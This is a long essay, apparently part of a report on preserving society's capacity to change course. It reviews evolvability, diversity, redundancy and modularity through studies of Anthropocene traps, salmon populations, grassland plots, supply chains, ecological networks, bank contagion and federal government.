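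The evidence suggests that selection can favour evolvability when challenges recur and competing lineages last long enough, but much of the evolvability in nature may be a by-product. There is therefore little reason to assume that competition will preserve a society's capacity for change. Institutions that have given up this capacity may do better during a long calm period.

### Fourteen traps

The most direct attempt to apply evolvability to civilization comes from the Stockholm Resilience Centre. In *Evolution of the polycrisis* (2023), Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues started from the evolutionary trap, in which a once-useful behaviour becomes harmful because the environment has changed. Seabirds that mistake floating plastic for food are a standard example. The researchers looked for global equivalents, which they call Anthropocene traps after the proposed name for the age of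 human influence on the planet.

A candidate had to begin as something useful, show actual or predicted harm to human well-being, and contain a mechanism that makes it harder to leave. Through surveys and workshops the researchers arrived at 14:

- **Global:** simplification, growth for its own sake, ecological overshoot, division between countries, and contagion
- **Technological:** infrastructure lock-in, chemical pollution, existential technology such as nuclear weapons, technological autonomy, and misinformation
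- **Structural:** short-termism, overconsumption, disconnection from nature, and loss of local social ties

The researchers describe four phases of a trap, using antibiotic resistance as an example. First, doctors adopt antibiotics. Farms and hospitals then come to depend on them. Resistance spreads unnoticed because monitoring is poor. Finally, the health system can't do without drugs that are losing their effect. The researchers estimate that 12 of the 14 traps may have reached the last phase and that ten are growing.

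Technological autonomy is the danger that automated systems people rely on will stop serving human needs. In 2023 the researchers judged that it was in the second or third phase and growing, and that it was one of only two traps that had not yet closed. They expected it to close because people rarely lose a technology once they have invented it. They also judged that it worsens eight other traps, and that no trap worsens more. If they were right, acting early on this trap was unusually worthwhile.

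These ratings are the opinions of three of the researchers, with help from their co-authors, and they describe the result as a first step. Another team might well have drawn up a different list. The general idea is more valuable than the scores, particularly the observation that a trap can be a path of continuing change as well as a fixed state. Chemists keep inventing drugs and bacteria keep evolving resistance, yet nobody can easily leave the contest. A society can be full of innovation and still be locked in, and a count of patents would not show this.

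Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues propose that humanity needs evolvability to escape such traps, and they divide it into five capacities: recognizing traps and setting goals, measuring progress and looking ahead, reorganizing and innovating, preparing for surprises, and managing conflict. This is sensible advice, but it is far from the biological idea, since bacteria evolve without setting goals or looking ahead. The definition also includes persistence, adaptive capacity and the ability to transform a system, which can work against one another. A country's high score wouldn't show which of these it was good at.

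### Variation, inheritance and selection in institutions

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues use human well-being instead of fitness to avoid the debate over what counts as fitness in a culture. A measure closer to the biological one would need a cultural counterpart to each part of the evolutionary process. The table gives one rough set of counterparts.

| | In bacteria | In institutions | What an assessor could count |
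|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutations | Differences between the rules of towns, firms or agencies | Distinct designs in use for one task; new designs tried each year |
| Inheritance | Copying of DNA | Statutes, manuals, training and imitation | How much of a reform survives ten years, or being copied elsewhere |
| Selection | Survival and reproduction | Budgets, elections, court rulings and bankruptcy | How often good results lead to wider use, and bad results to closure |

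Evolution requires variation, inheritance and selection. A country that runs hundreds of pilot projects but abandons them all when the grants end has variation, but no inheritance. If its ministries faithfully copy whatever the capital does, nothing varies. Selection is probably missing most often, because governments seldom close a programme just because another works better.

The biological formula could be applied directly to some traits. Suppose that towns recycle 20% of their waste on average, with a variance of 8 between towns. Half of this variance comes from differences in rules that any town could adopt, and half from housing density, which towns can't copy. The copyable variance is therefore 4, and the mean-scaled evolvability is 1%, as with the flowers. If the national government then imposes the average rule everywhere, the average recycling rate may stay at 20%, but the copyable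 variance and the evolvability would fall to zero, a loss of options that can't be seen in the average.

It would also miss some options. A legislature can pass a law that no town has tried, so it can change course without any existing variation. People can reason about untested designs, borrow from history and combine ideas on purpose. This makes societies more evolvable than the formula implies, and makes their evolvability much harder to measure. In principle, an assessor could count how many untried designs people are free to propose and test on a small scale, and how many of those tests end without serious harm. Nobody appears to have built such an index, so there is no record of predictions to check.

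Whether evolvability keeps futures open also depends on who controls selection. A dictator could let every province experiment with methods of censorship, promote the officials whose methods work best and make the other officials copy those methods. That system would have plenty of variation, reliable inheritance and strong selection, and it would keep getting better at preventing change. Any overall evolvability score would fail the lock-in test in this case. It would also fail for MacAskill's regime if the regime's AGI allowed endless invention in medicine and engineering while enforcing one constitution forever.

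Biologists avoid part of this problem by measuring evolvability one trait at a time. An animal's fertility can be highly evolvable while its bone length is barely so. An assessor could likewise ignore the average and measure the trait that matters most for later choice, which is how a society selects its rulers and amends its basic rules. If people may not propose an alternative, try it in even one city, or spread it when it works, the evolvability of that trait is close to zero, however inventive the society is otherwise. In the dictator's case, this figure would start to fall when he first banned local experiments in self-government, possibly years before his hold on power was secure.

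## Diversity and redundancy: when variety protects a function

Selection acts on variety, but variety can also protect a system that isn't evolving. If a town draws its water from a river and a deep well, the well may keep running through a drought that empties the river. This is why advice to diversify is common in finance, farming and conservation. The advice is usually good, but the number of different parts in a system is a poor measure of how well they protect it.

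### Four meanings of diversity

Suppose a hospital has three identical diesel generators in its basement, any one of which could power the building. Its diversity, measured simply as the number of generator types, is as low as possible. Functional diversity, the range of different jobs the parts do, is also minimal because all three make electricity. Redundancy, having several components that can perform the same function, is high because two generators can break down without causing a blackout. But a flood in the basement would stop all three because the hospital lacks response diversity, which is variation in how components that perform the same function react to a disturbance. Moving one generator to the roof would add some response diversity without adding a machine or a new type.

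Coral reefs have response diversity naturally. *Response Diversity as a Sustainability Strategy* (Walker, Crépin and colleagues, 2023) describes how small territorial fish, sea urchins and roaming schools of larger fish all keep algae under control. A local storm can kill the less mobile grazers, but the schools range over a much wider area and can keep eating the algae. On rangelands, some minor grasses serve the same function as the dominant, more productive ones and can replace them after drought or heavy grazing, though the minor grasses might seem superfluous to a farmer who looked only at yields in good years.

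### Why numbers help less than they seem to

A short formula shows how much protection numbers give. Take n components, such as farms, whose output varies from year to year with the same variance, σ². Let r be the correlation between any two of them, so that r is 0 if their outputs are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in step. Then:

variance of the average = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

The first term comes from fluctuations particular to each farm, which tend to cancel out as farms are added. The second comes from fluctuations the farms share, which don't cancel. The table gives the variance of the average as a multiple of σ².

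| Number of components | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 | 0.505 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

When r is 0.5, going from 10 farms to 100 lowers the variance of their average only from 0.55σ² to 0.505σ². Keeping the original ten farms and cutting their correlation to 0.2 lowers it to 0.28σ², six times the reduction. No matter how many components there are, their average is never steadier than the average of 1/r independent ones, or two when r is 0.5. Insurers face the same limit. If r between claims is only 0.02, the average claim across a million policies is no steadier than it would be across 50 independent ones. Walker and colleagues note that reinsurance, which spreads risks among insurers around the world, falls short when climate change makes disasters strike many places together.

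The formula applies to averages and totals, such as a harvest. Shared causes of failure matter even more for functions that need only one working component. Suppose a town has five pumps, any one of which can supply enough water, and each has a 0.1 chance of failing in a storm. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five run off a power line that has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of losing the water supply is slightly more than 1 in 100. Adding a sixth pump on the same line would hardly change that figure, but adding one with its own engine would lower it.

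Past records can understate these shared causes. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal for six days, stopping hundreds of vessels. Importers who bought from several countries may have thought their supplies were independent, and in ordinary years the supplies may have been.

### Salmon that don't all fail together

Sockeye salmon return to breed where they hatched, so Bristol Bay in Alaska has several hundred separate populations. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reports detectable genetic differences between fish in streams less than a mile apart. According to Scientific American, Daniel Schindler and colleagues (2010) analysed five decades of records from the bay, including the fish's ages and return times. They estimated that total returns varied 2.2 times less than they would if all the fish belonged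 to one uniform population. Fishery closures are expected only once every 20 or 30 years, but would be about ten times as frequent with a uniform population.

By the formula above, the several hundred populations provide about as much smoothing as five independent populations of equal size would, since 2.2² is roughly 5. That smoothing is still very valuable to people who live by fishing, but counting the populations would badly overstate it.

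The populations that matter also change. The University of Washington described an earlier study, by Ray Hilborn and colleagues, in which shifts in climate made populations that had once seemed insignificant into major ones and reduced some dominant populations to minor ones. A manager who had protected only the most productive streams would have left out populations that later became important.

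Populations can also lose their protective value without disappearing. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* compared salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska, with those in the Snake River basin in the northwestern United States. Over 40 years, more than 90% of the Snake River populations became more synchronized, while the Bristol Bay sockeye showed no such trend. Hatcheries and large dams multiplied in the Snake River basin over the same period and may have made the fish and their habitats more alike, though the timing alone can't prove it. In a simulation, the synchronization reduced the benefit of having many populations.

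Price and colleagues (2021) found that the diversity of sockeye salmon populations in Canada's Skeena River had fallen by 70% over about a century, yet total returns were no more variable than before. One likely reason is that people had artificially boosted a single population. Diversity is therefore only one way to keep a total steady, so its steadiness is poor evidence that diversity has survived.

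### What grassland experiments add

Rivers differ in too many ways for field records to isolate the effect of diversity. Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, avoided this problem by sowing 168 plots in Minnesota with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 plant species picked at random from a list of 18. They weighed samples of each plot's growth every August for ten years, during which growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold. They measured a plot's stability as its average growth divided by the standard deviation of that growth over time.

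Plots with 16 species were about 70% more stable than plots with one. Individual species, however, became less stable as the number of species rose. Earlier theory had predicted both results, so diversity passes the prediction test here, at least for the steadiness of plant growth. (This is closer to Holling's stability than to his resilience.)

Two effects explained the result. Fluctuations averaged out across species that did not rise and fall fully together, and richer plots grew more. In the last five years, plots with 16 species had 180% more plant matter than single-species plots. The usual explanation is that some species make up for the failure of others. If this compensation had increased in richer plots, the species' combined covariance should have fallen as the number of species rose, but Tilman and colleagues found no sign of such a fall.

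The benefit can also take years to develop. Wagg, Roscher and colleagues (2022), in *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment*, followed plots in Jena, Germany, for 17 years. The stabilizing effect of extra species grew for about a decade and then levelled off. Differences in timing between species mattered more in the later years. A short trial might therefore have underestimated the effect of diversity.

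More species do not help against everything. *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability*, published in July 2026, describes experiments in which plant communities with more species resisted drought less well. Microbe communities with more species also resisted warming less well, although they were steadier over time. This may be because fast-growing species tolerate disturbance badly. In *Response diversity is a major driver of temporal stability* (2025), Danet, Kéfi and colleagues used a computer model of food webs and found that having more species increased stability only if the species responded differently to the environment.

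The most relevant result for optionality comes from a direct test of response diversity. Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026), in *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*, cut squares of turf from 39 German grasslands, divided each into four, replanted the pieces in one garden and changed how often they were mowed and fertilized. They had already used field records of 96 plant species to work out how each species' abundance varied with the intensity of farming. Communities whose species responded in more varied ways kept their greenness, measured from reflected light, more constant. But they also tended to lose species without replacing them, because the plants that suited the new conditions took over.

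Relying on diversity as insurance can deplete it. Suppose a country with ten industries survives a depression because three of them expand while the other seven die. Its national income might recover fully, and it would score well on an index of steady performance, but it would enter the next depression with only three industries.

### Suppliers and industries

The best-known economic study of this kind measured something close to response diversity. Gomez, Mejia and colleagues (2021), in *Supply chain diversity buffers cities against food shocks*, examined flows of crops, live animals, animal feed and meat into 284 American metropolitan areas from 2012 to 2015, when severe droughts hit much of the country. They did not just count suppliers. They rated how different each supplying area was from the city it supplied, using distance, climate, degree of urbanization, main industry and membership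 of the same trading cluster. They sorted suppliers into 15 bands by this rating and calculated:

D = −Σ p ln p / ln 15

Here p is the share of the city's supply that comes from each band. The measure is a version of Shannon diversity, which rises as supply is spread more evenly over more bands. A city that gets everything from one band scores 0, one that draws equally on two bands scores 0.26, and one that draws equally on all 15 scores 1.

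Among the least diverse sixth of supply chains, about one in four had a year in which deliveries fell more than 15% below the four-year average, compared with about one in 200 among the most diverse sixth. More diverse chains also had fewer shocks that affected two or more kinds of food.

The difference is large, but the evidence has gaps. Gomez and colleagues had direct data on only 69 of the metropolitan areas and estimated the rest by dividing up the flows of larger regions, although the pattern also held in the original 69. Two suppliers that are equally unlike the city also fall into the same band, even if they are very unlike each other. Most importantly, the paper presents its model as valid for any hazard, but most of the shocks it is based on came from drought. A nationwide fuel shortage could stop deliveries from every band at once. *Cities can benefit from complex supply chains*,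 a later study of 69 cities, found that characteristics of the cities themselves also reduced the intensity of shocks, so the suppliers are only part of the explanation.

A Dutch study by Koen Frenken, Frank van Oort and Thijs Verburg (2007) shows why it matters which industries a region has by splitting the Shannon diversity of its employment into two parts. Unrelated variety is the spread of jobs across broad sectors, and related variety is the spread within each sector. A region whose workers are divided equally among four kinds of shipbuilding has the same total diversity as one whose workers are divided equally among two kinds of shipbuilding and two kinds of dairy farming. But if orders for ships stopped, only the second region would have half its jobs in another industry.

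In Dutch regions between 1996 and 2002, related variety (a mix of similar industries) went with faster job growth, while unrelated variety (a mix of dissimilar ones) went with slower growth in unemployment. This fits the idea that knowledge spreads between similar industries and that a mix of dissimilar ones helps protect a region against unemployment. A region may have to choose between the two kinds of variety. The study covers a mostly prosperous period and measured changes in employment rather than how regions recover from a deep slump.

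### What economic indices leave out

Regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, H, which is the sum of the squared shares of all the firms in a market. Ten equal firms give 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one firm has 55% and nine have 5% each, H is about 0.33, close to the figure for three equal firms. The index fits neatly into the variance formula. If the components have unequal shares but are equally variable, then:

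variance of the total, relative to its size = σ²[H + (1 − H)r]

So H gives an assessor only one of the two quantities the formula requires and leaves out r. Ten equal power companies that all burn gas from one pipeline score very well on concentration but have very little protection. Conversely, Walker and colleagues report that in 2017 Australia imported 5,950 kinds of product, mostly from five countries, yet only one import in 20 counted as vulnerable.

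Diversity also depends on whether shares are measured by quantity or by value. *Seasonal asynchrony and harvest diversification contribute to demersal finfish fisheries stability in Chesapeake Bay* found that catching a wider range of fish steadied the quantity landed in Maryland but not its revenue, because most of the value came from striped bass.

César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann introduced a more ambitious measure, economic complexity, in 2009. It starts with the products that make up a larger share of a country's exports than of world trade. A country scores well if it exports many such products and few other countries can export them. The method then repeatedly adjusts each country's score using the scores of other countries that export the same goods. Few countries export rough diamonds, for example, but many of them export little else, so diamonds add little to a country's score.

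A complexity index comes closer to measuring optionality than a concentration index does, because it is meant to measure know-how that people could apply to new products. But it usually relies on data about trade in goods, so it misses most services and any goods made only for the domestic market. A country can also score well even if most of its income depends on one sophisticated industry. Neither index shows who decides what the country will make next.

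### Response diversity as a strategy, and its price

Walker and colleagues want governments and companies to build response diversity deliberately. They extend the term from ecology to cover all the ways a society can respond to disruptions of any kind, and connect it with keeping options open for the unexpected. Some responses spread risk over space, such as trade, which needs transport, while others spread it over time, such as storing grain. They suggest that every sector should ask which disruptions it might face and how each proposed saving would change its range of responses. They argue from examples and do not test whether societies that follow this advice do better.

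Spare capacity and alternative suppliers reduce efficiency in ordinary years, which is why many regions had cut their emergency stocks of medical supplies before COVID-19. The people who pay for this protection may not be the ones who benefit. Protection can also encourage risk-taking. Some crop insurance pays out whenever rainfall drops below a set level, and farmers who have it seem more inclined to plant profitable but riskier crops. If many farmers choose the same crops, the insurance reduces crop diversity across the landscape.

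Walker and colleagues also cite a result from control theory, that a feedback system made more robust to disturbances of one frequency becomes more fragile at others. This is a sound reason not to prepare only for the last crisis. Taken literally, it would also mean that no society can reduce its total fragility, which seems too strong because societies can add new resources as well as rearrange the ones they have.

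Their most useful idea is "false" response diversity. A fishing household may try to protect itself against bad catches by repairing nets, selling equipment and finding new buyers, but all of these sources of income depend on there being fish. *Food systems for resilient futures* argues more generally that diversity can increase resilience when things respond differently to shocks, but need not do so by itself.

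### How to measure it

Walker and colleagues think numerical metrics have limited use for response diversity, because it arises from many attributes and any one of them could be the weak point in a particular disturbance. Ecologists have nevertheless tried. Ross and Petchey, in *Exploring the biotic drivers of ecological stability through a global collaborative network*, describe three approaches:

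1. Measure traits that probably govern how species respond, such as leaf area, and calculate how varied they are.
2. Test whether species respond differently to a change, with yes or no as the answer.
3. Measure each species' performance across a range of conditions, and compare how steeply it rises or falls at each point.

The third is the most informative because it measures responses directly. The researchers applied it to four single-celled species at temperatures from 18 to 26°C. On their scale, where 1 means identical responses, the median score was 1.18 for the species' growth rates and 1.07 for the largest populations they could sustain, so how diverse the species looked depended on which aspect of performance the researchers chose. Adding a second stress, such as salt, makes the measurement harder, since a species' response to heat may depend on how salty the water is.

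There is no consensus on which approach to use. Ross, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-led priorities for a response diversity research agenda in ecology*, surveyed 69 researchers who work on response diversity. Of these, 41% thought the concept was clear and 45% thought it was not. Thirty-eight said it had no widely accepted definition, 21 were unsure, and the ten who said it had one did not agree on what it was. Some respondents asked "response to what?", which is a fair objection to any score calculated without specifying a disturbance. The response rate was 18%, and most replies came from Europe and North America, so the percentages are rough.

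The experts wanted more coordination but warned that a single standard metric would be too restrictive, and the Response Diversity Network's *Expert led priorities* instead proposes a taxonomy of the different concepts. Petchey and colleagues (2026) say in *Response balance* that it remains unclear how to gather the trait data that large-scale measurement would need. If ecologists have this difficulty with plants and microbes, which they can grow under controlled conditions, a score for a whole civilization is a long way off. A new kind of shock, such as one that advanced AI might cause, would also have no past range of conditions over which to compare responses.

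### When everyone diversifies in the same way

Each part of a system can become more diverse while the parts become more alike. Walker and colleagues give the example of banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Individual banks spread their risks, but many managed them with similar models, so responses became uniform across the sector.

An example with two banks and two assets shows the effect. Each asset has a 0.1 chance of failing, independently of the other. At first, each bank holds one asset and fails if that asset does. Then both banks diversify, so that each holds half of each asset. The result depends on whether a bank can survive losing half its holdings.

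| | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that exactly one fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Half of each, one loss fatal | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Half of each, one loss survivable | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

If losing one asset is enough to make a bank fail, diversifying makes joint failure 19 times as likely. Each bank now fails if either asset does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the other bank always fails with it. If a bank can survive losing one asset, diversifying makes each bank a tenth as likely to fail, and joint failure is no more likely than before. That is a clear improvement for the banks' customers, but the banks now always fail together, whereas when they held different assets, one bank survived in 18 of every 19 cases in which a bank failed.

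The usual indices wouldn't show the danger. Each bank's concentration falls from 1 to 0.5, which looks like an improvement. A measure for the whole sector wouldn't change, because the two banks together hold equal amounts of both assets before and after they diversify. To detect the danger, an assessor would have to compare the banks with each other. The example assumes that neither bank has lent to the other, so contagion between them would be an additional risk. Organizations that each use several AI models could face a similar danger if those models tend to fail on the same problems.

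If ten provinces each adopt the same mixture of ten policies, every province looks varied, but none can serve as a comparison for the others, and a fault in the mixture affects them all. If each province instead adopted a different one of the ten policies, each would take a greater risk, but the country would have more to learn from and copy.

### Diversity in the means of changing course

Like resilience, response diversity can protect a harmful regime. A dictator might keep five security services, recruit them from different regions and pay them from different sources, so that no single mutiny or budget crisis could disable them all. A general index of variety would therefore fail the lock-in test too. Walker and colleagues say that the aim in an undesirable state should be a diversity of ways out.

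The measure becomes much more useful if an assessor applies it to replacing a government. Suppose a country can remove a ruler who breaks the constitution through an election, an impeachment or a court ruling, and each has a 0.5 chance of working. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88. If one party controls the electoral commission, the legislature and the appointment of judges, all three may succeed or fail together. In that case the chance is only 0.5, even if each route is as likely to work as before. An index that counted the routes listed in the constitution would record no change.

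Constitutional crises are too rare to estimate such correlations from past cases. An assessor could instead trace what the routes have in common, such as who appoints the officials, who pays them and whose computer systems they use. A ruler would probably have to take control of these shared supports before he could safely ignore an election, so the warning could come while voters still had time to act.

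## Modularity: containing failures in networks and in government

Parts of a system can fail together because they depend on the same thing, as the town's five pumps depended on one power line, or because failure spreads from one part to the next. A firebreak between two stands of trees may confine a fire to one stand, though it won't prevent the fire from starting. Modularity is the division of a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. It confines the side effects of mutations in organisms, and it might similarly keep a collapse in one part of a banking system or federation from spreading to the rest.

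### May's limit on complexity

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, showed mathematically that large, highly connected random networks are less stable than simple ones. Until the 1970s, most ecologists had believed the opposite about ecosystems. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) restates and extends May's result.

Suppose a community has S species, and each species has a chance C, the connectance, of affecting any other. The strengths of these effects vary around an average of zero with a standard deviation of σ. Left to itself, each species would return to equilibrium at a rate of 1. When S is large, the whole community will almost certainly return to equilibrium after a small disturbance if:

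σ√(SC) < 1

If the left side is above 1, the community will almost certainly move away from equilibrium, and it may lose species. With σ at 0.3 and C at 0.1, the limit is 111 species. The left side is 0.3 × √10 = 0.95 for 100 species and 0.3 × √20 = 1.34 for 200.

The square root arises because the effects of different species partly cancel. On average, SC other species affect each one, and their effects are as likely to be positive as negative, so the combined effect grows only with the square root of their number. The community is stable as long as this combined effect is weaker than each species' own tendency to return to equilibrium.

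The result depends on strong assumptions. May assumed that every species regulates itself equally strongly and that the effect of foxes on rabbits is independent of the effect of rabbits on foxes. He considered only small disturbances, so his criterion concerns what Holling called stability and does not measure how large a shock the community could absorb. He also assumed that the community has an equilibrium at which every species is present, which *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) examines.

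Real ecosystems can escape the limit because their interactions are not random. Foxes, for example, benefit from rabbits but harm them. Allesina and Tang worked out the limit for networks in which every interacting pair is a predator and its prey, and for networks in which both species in each pair either help each other or harm each other. The table applies their criteria to the example above.

| Type of interaction | σ√(SC) must stay below | Largest stable number of species |
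|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 111 |
| Predator and prey | 2.75 | 841 |
| Mixture of mutual help and competition | 0.61 | 41 |

More rabbits lead to more foxes, and more foxes lead to fewer rabbits, so a change in either population tends to correct itself. If two species help each other, a change in either one tends to grow.

Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, tested May's prediction on 116 food webs from seas, fresh water and land. Stability was unrelated to the number of species, the connectance or the variation in interaction strength. The real webs had many weak interactions and a few strong ones. When the researchers replaced this pattern with normally distributed interaction strengths, the more complex webs became less stable, as May's theory predicts. The results also did not fit Allesina and Tang's refinement of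 the theory, which predicts that a preponderance of weak interactions should make predator–prey networks less stable. However, the webs had only 6 to 54 species or groups of species, and the mathematics is for very large networks.

Jacquet and colleagues calculated stability from models of who eats whom and did not observe the ecosystems recovering. Even so, May's criterion predicts stability poorly. Ecologists can use it as a baseline for finding what keeps complex systems stable. An assessor who only counted the links between firms or countries would learn little about how fragile the whole system was.

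### Do separate blocks help?

May also suggested that communities would be more likely to be stable if their interactions were arranged in blocks. In his example, 12 species with a connectance of 15% have practically no chance of being stable, while three separate blocks of four species, each with a connectance of 45%, have a 35% chance.

May's own formula doesn't account for this seemingly strong advantage of modularity. The product SC is 1.8 for both the undivided community (12 × 0.15) and each block (4 × 0.45), so the formula gives the same result for both. The blocks do better because the formula is accurate only for large networks. In a block of four species, chance matters more, and some blocks are stable even when the formula predicts they won't be.

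Whether dividing a large network makes it more stable depends on what happens to the links between the parts. If the unstable community of 200 species is split in half and the links between the halves disappear, each half has 100 species and a connectance of 0.1. This gives 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, so both halves are stable. But if every species replaces its lost links with new ones inside its own half, the connectance there doubles to 0.2. The result is again 0.3 × √20 = 1.34, and neither half is stable. A country that stops importing grain and buys the same amount from its own farmers resembles the second case, because it has shifted its dependence to domestic suppliers without reducing it.

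In *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016) compared networks of 1,000 species split into two groups with unstructured networks that had the same number and strength of interactions. When the groups were about the same size, modularity made the network moderately more stable if the average interaction was harmful, and made no difference if the average was zero or above. When the groups were unequal, the benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, and modularity always made the network less stable if the average interaction was beneficial. In simulated food webs, the benefit almost vanished.

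*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) cites a study in which compartments made food webs more stable but made networks of mutual help, such as plants and their pollinators, less stable. Grilli and colleagues conclude that one can't tell whether a network's structure is stabilizing without also knowing how strong the interactions are and whether they help or harm. Judging the structure of a civilization would similarly require knowing what each link carries.

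### Measuring modularity

The usual measure of modularity compares a network with chance. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, defines it, up to a constant, as the number of links that fall within groups minus the number one would expect if the links were random. As a fraction of all links, the score for a given division into groups is:

Q = Σ [L_c / L − (d_c / 2L)²]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links in the network, L_c is the number inside group c, and d_c is the number of link ends attached to members of that group. Each link has two ends, so the network has 2L ends.

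For example, two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in total, three of them inside each triangle. Each triangle has seven of the 14 link ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, and Q is about 0.36. Treating all six points as one group would give 1 − 1 = 0, so the division into triangles is better.

A method based on the score can find real divisions. Newman applied one to a record of friendships in an American karate club in the 1970s. The method divided the members into exactly the two groups that formed when the club later split over a dispute.

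A high modularity score can also arise by chance. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* shows that a large network can be divided in so many ways that some divisions will look modular even when the links are random. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) therefore advises treating a score as meaningful only if it is well above the best score for random networks of the same size, in which each point has about as many links as it does in the original network.

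Q also depends on the number of groups. Cutting the link between the two triangles raises Q only to 0.5, although nothing can then pass between them. Ten equal groups with a fifth of their links running between groups score 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. This network scores higher than the separated triangles even though a failure in it could still reach every group.

### Mites, springtails and the cost of separation

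In the classic experiment on barriers, reported in *Experimental studies on predation*, Huffaker (1958) kept a plant-eating mite with a mite that preys on it. He set out oranges and rubber balls on trays and covered part of each orange with wax to control how much food the prey had. In simple layouts the predators found and ate all the prey, then starved. Huffaker then added petroleum jelly barriers, which slowed the predators, and small posts from which the prey could drift away on silk threads.

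With these changes, both species lasted through three population cycles in eight months. Macmillan's textbook account, *Populations of consumers and consumed populations fluctuate in regular cycles*, explains that prey facing extermination on one orange kept colonizing others before the predators reached them. Aphids seem to do something similar outdoors. In *Predator–prey interactions in a ladybeetle–aphid system depend on spatial scale*, ladybeetles severely reduced the aphids wherever the two met, but the aphids colonized new patches faster than the ladybeetles and occupied many more of them.

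In a follow-up with a larger and more complex habitat, Huffaker, Shea and Herman (1963) kept the two mite species together for 490 days, until a disease ended the experiment. When they tripled the food for the prey and changed nothing else, the predators multiplied and overexploited the prey in every trial. The layout had protected the prey for more than a year, but it stopped doing so once there were enough predators to search it. Similarly, a barrier that contains failures today may not contain them after rapid growth.

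The prey survived because the barriers held back the predators more than the prey. Complete isolation would have been fatal, so the best barriers block what destroys a local population but let through what can restore it. Suppose ten isolated settlements each have a 10% chance of dying out in any year. After 50 years, the chance that even one survives is about 5%. If survivors can always resettle an empty site before the next year, all ten are lost only if they die out in the same year. If their failures are independent, the chance of that in any given year is one in ten billion.

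Luis Gilarranz and colleagues tested modularity more directly in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations* (2017). They kept springtails, tiny soil animals, in networks of local populations, disturbed one population and tracked how far the effects spread. Modular networks contained much of the damage within the group of populations where it began.

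In a computer model of the same system, more modular networks supported fewer animals in total when there was no disturbance. Even a small local disturbance offset this disadvantage, because modularity protected most of the populations from it. This is good evidence that modularity can contain damage, but a modular network may look inefficient until something goes wrong.

Separation can also keep benefits from spreading. In *Local Perturbations Do Not Affect Stability of Laboratory Fruitfly Metapopulations*, Dey and Joshi (2007) added flies every generation to one population in a network. That population became steadier, but the stability of the network as a whole did not change detectably. A rich province in a loosely connected federation might likewise do very well without helping the others.

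### Banks as an ecosystem

After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, May returned to networks with Andrew Haldane, then an official at the Bank of England. Their article *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011) treats banks as the points of a network and the loans between them as links. Each bank owns loans to other banks and outside assets such as mortgages, and it owes money to depositors and other banks. Its capital is what it owns minus what it owes. A bank fails if its losses exceed its capital, and the banks that lent to it then lose money.

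Bank failures can also spread without direct loans. A bank in trouble may sell assets in a hurry, which lowers their price and weakens every other bank that holds them. Frightened banks may also stop lending to each other.

Haldane and May concluded from these models that regulators should require banks to hold more capital, particularly the banks whose failure would do the most damage. They also recommended that regulators monitor the diversity of the whole system, since banks that each diversify can end up alike, and consider making the system more modular, for example by separating ordinary banking from riskier trading.

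*Nature* printed two responses alongside the article. The physicist Neil Johnson warned that proposing policy by analogy is risky, while the economist Thomas Lux defended the use of network theory. Johnson's warning has force because banks, unlike species, can react to news of another bank's collapse by withdrawing their loans the same day. Banks also change their links in response to the rules meant to control them, so a regulator who separates two activities may find that firms outside the rules have reconnected them.

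The models are still useful, because their central claims don't depend on the analogy. Suppose there are 12 banks, each with capital of 2, and one of them fails. Its lenders share its unpaid debts equally. In one version all 12 banks lend to each other, and in the other they lend only within three separate groups of four.

| Unpaid debts of the failed bank | Banks that fail in a single network | Banks that fail in three groups |
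|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 4 |
| 33 | 12 | 4 |

If the failed bank leaves 12 in unpaid debts, its 11 lenders in the single network lose about 1.1 each and survive, but its three lenders in the grouped network lose 4 each and fail. If it leaves 33, the 11 lenders lose 3 each and the entire single network fails, while only four banks fail in the grouped network, as before.

In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved that dense connections make a financial network safer as long as shocks are small enough, but that the same connections spread the damage once a shock exceeds a certain size.

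The single network will therefore tend to look better in records from ordinary years, since most shocks are small. In the example, it does better whenever the debts are between 6 and 22. Whether three groups are worth the extra failures depends on how much worse it is to lose all 12 banks than to lose four. The argument for separation is much stronger for a civilization that might not recover from a total collapse than for a banking system, which a government can rebuild.

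### Governments with several centres

Polycentricity is government by several partly independent decision-making centres. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the idea in 1961 to defend American cities whose many small governments reformers saw as a muddle. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis had defended federalism on similar grounds, writing that a single state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country."

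Brandeis's argument is about containing failures, but a federation also needs successes to spread. The best links are selective, as with Huffaker's mites. A failed pension scheme should stay in the province that tried it, but every other province should learn why it failed.

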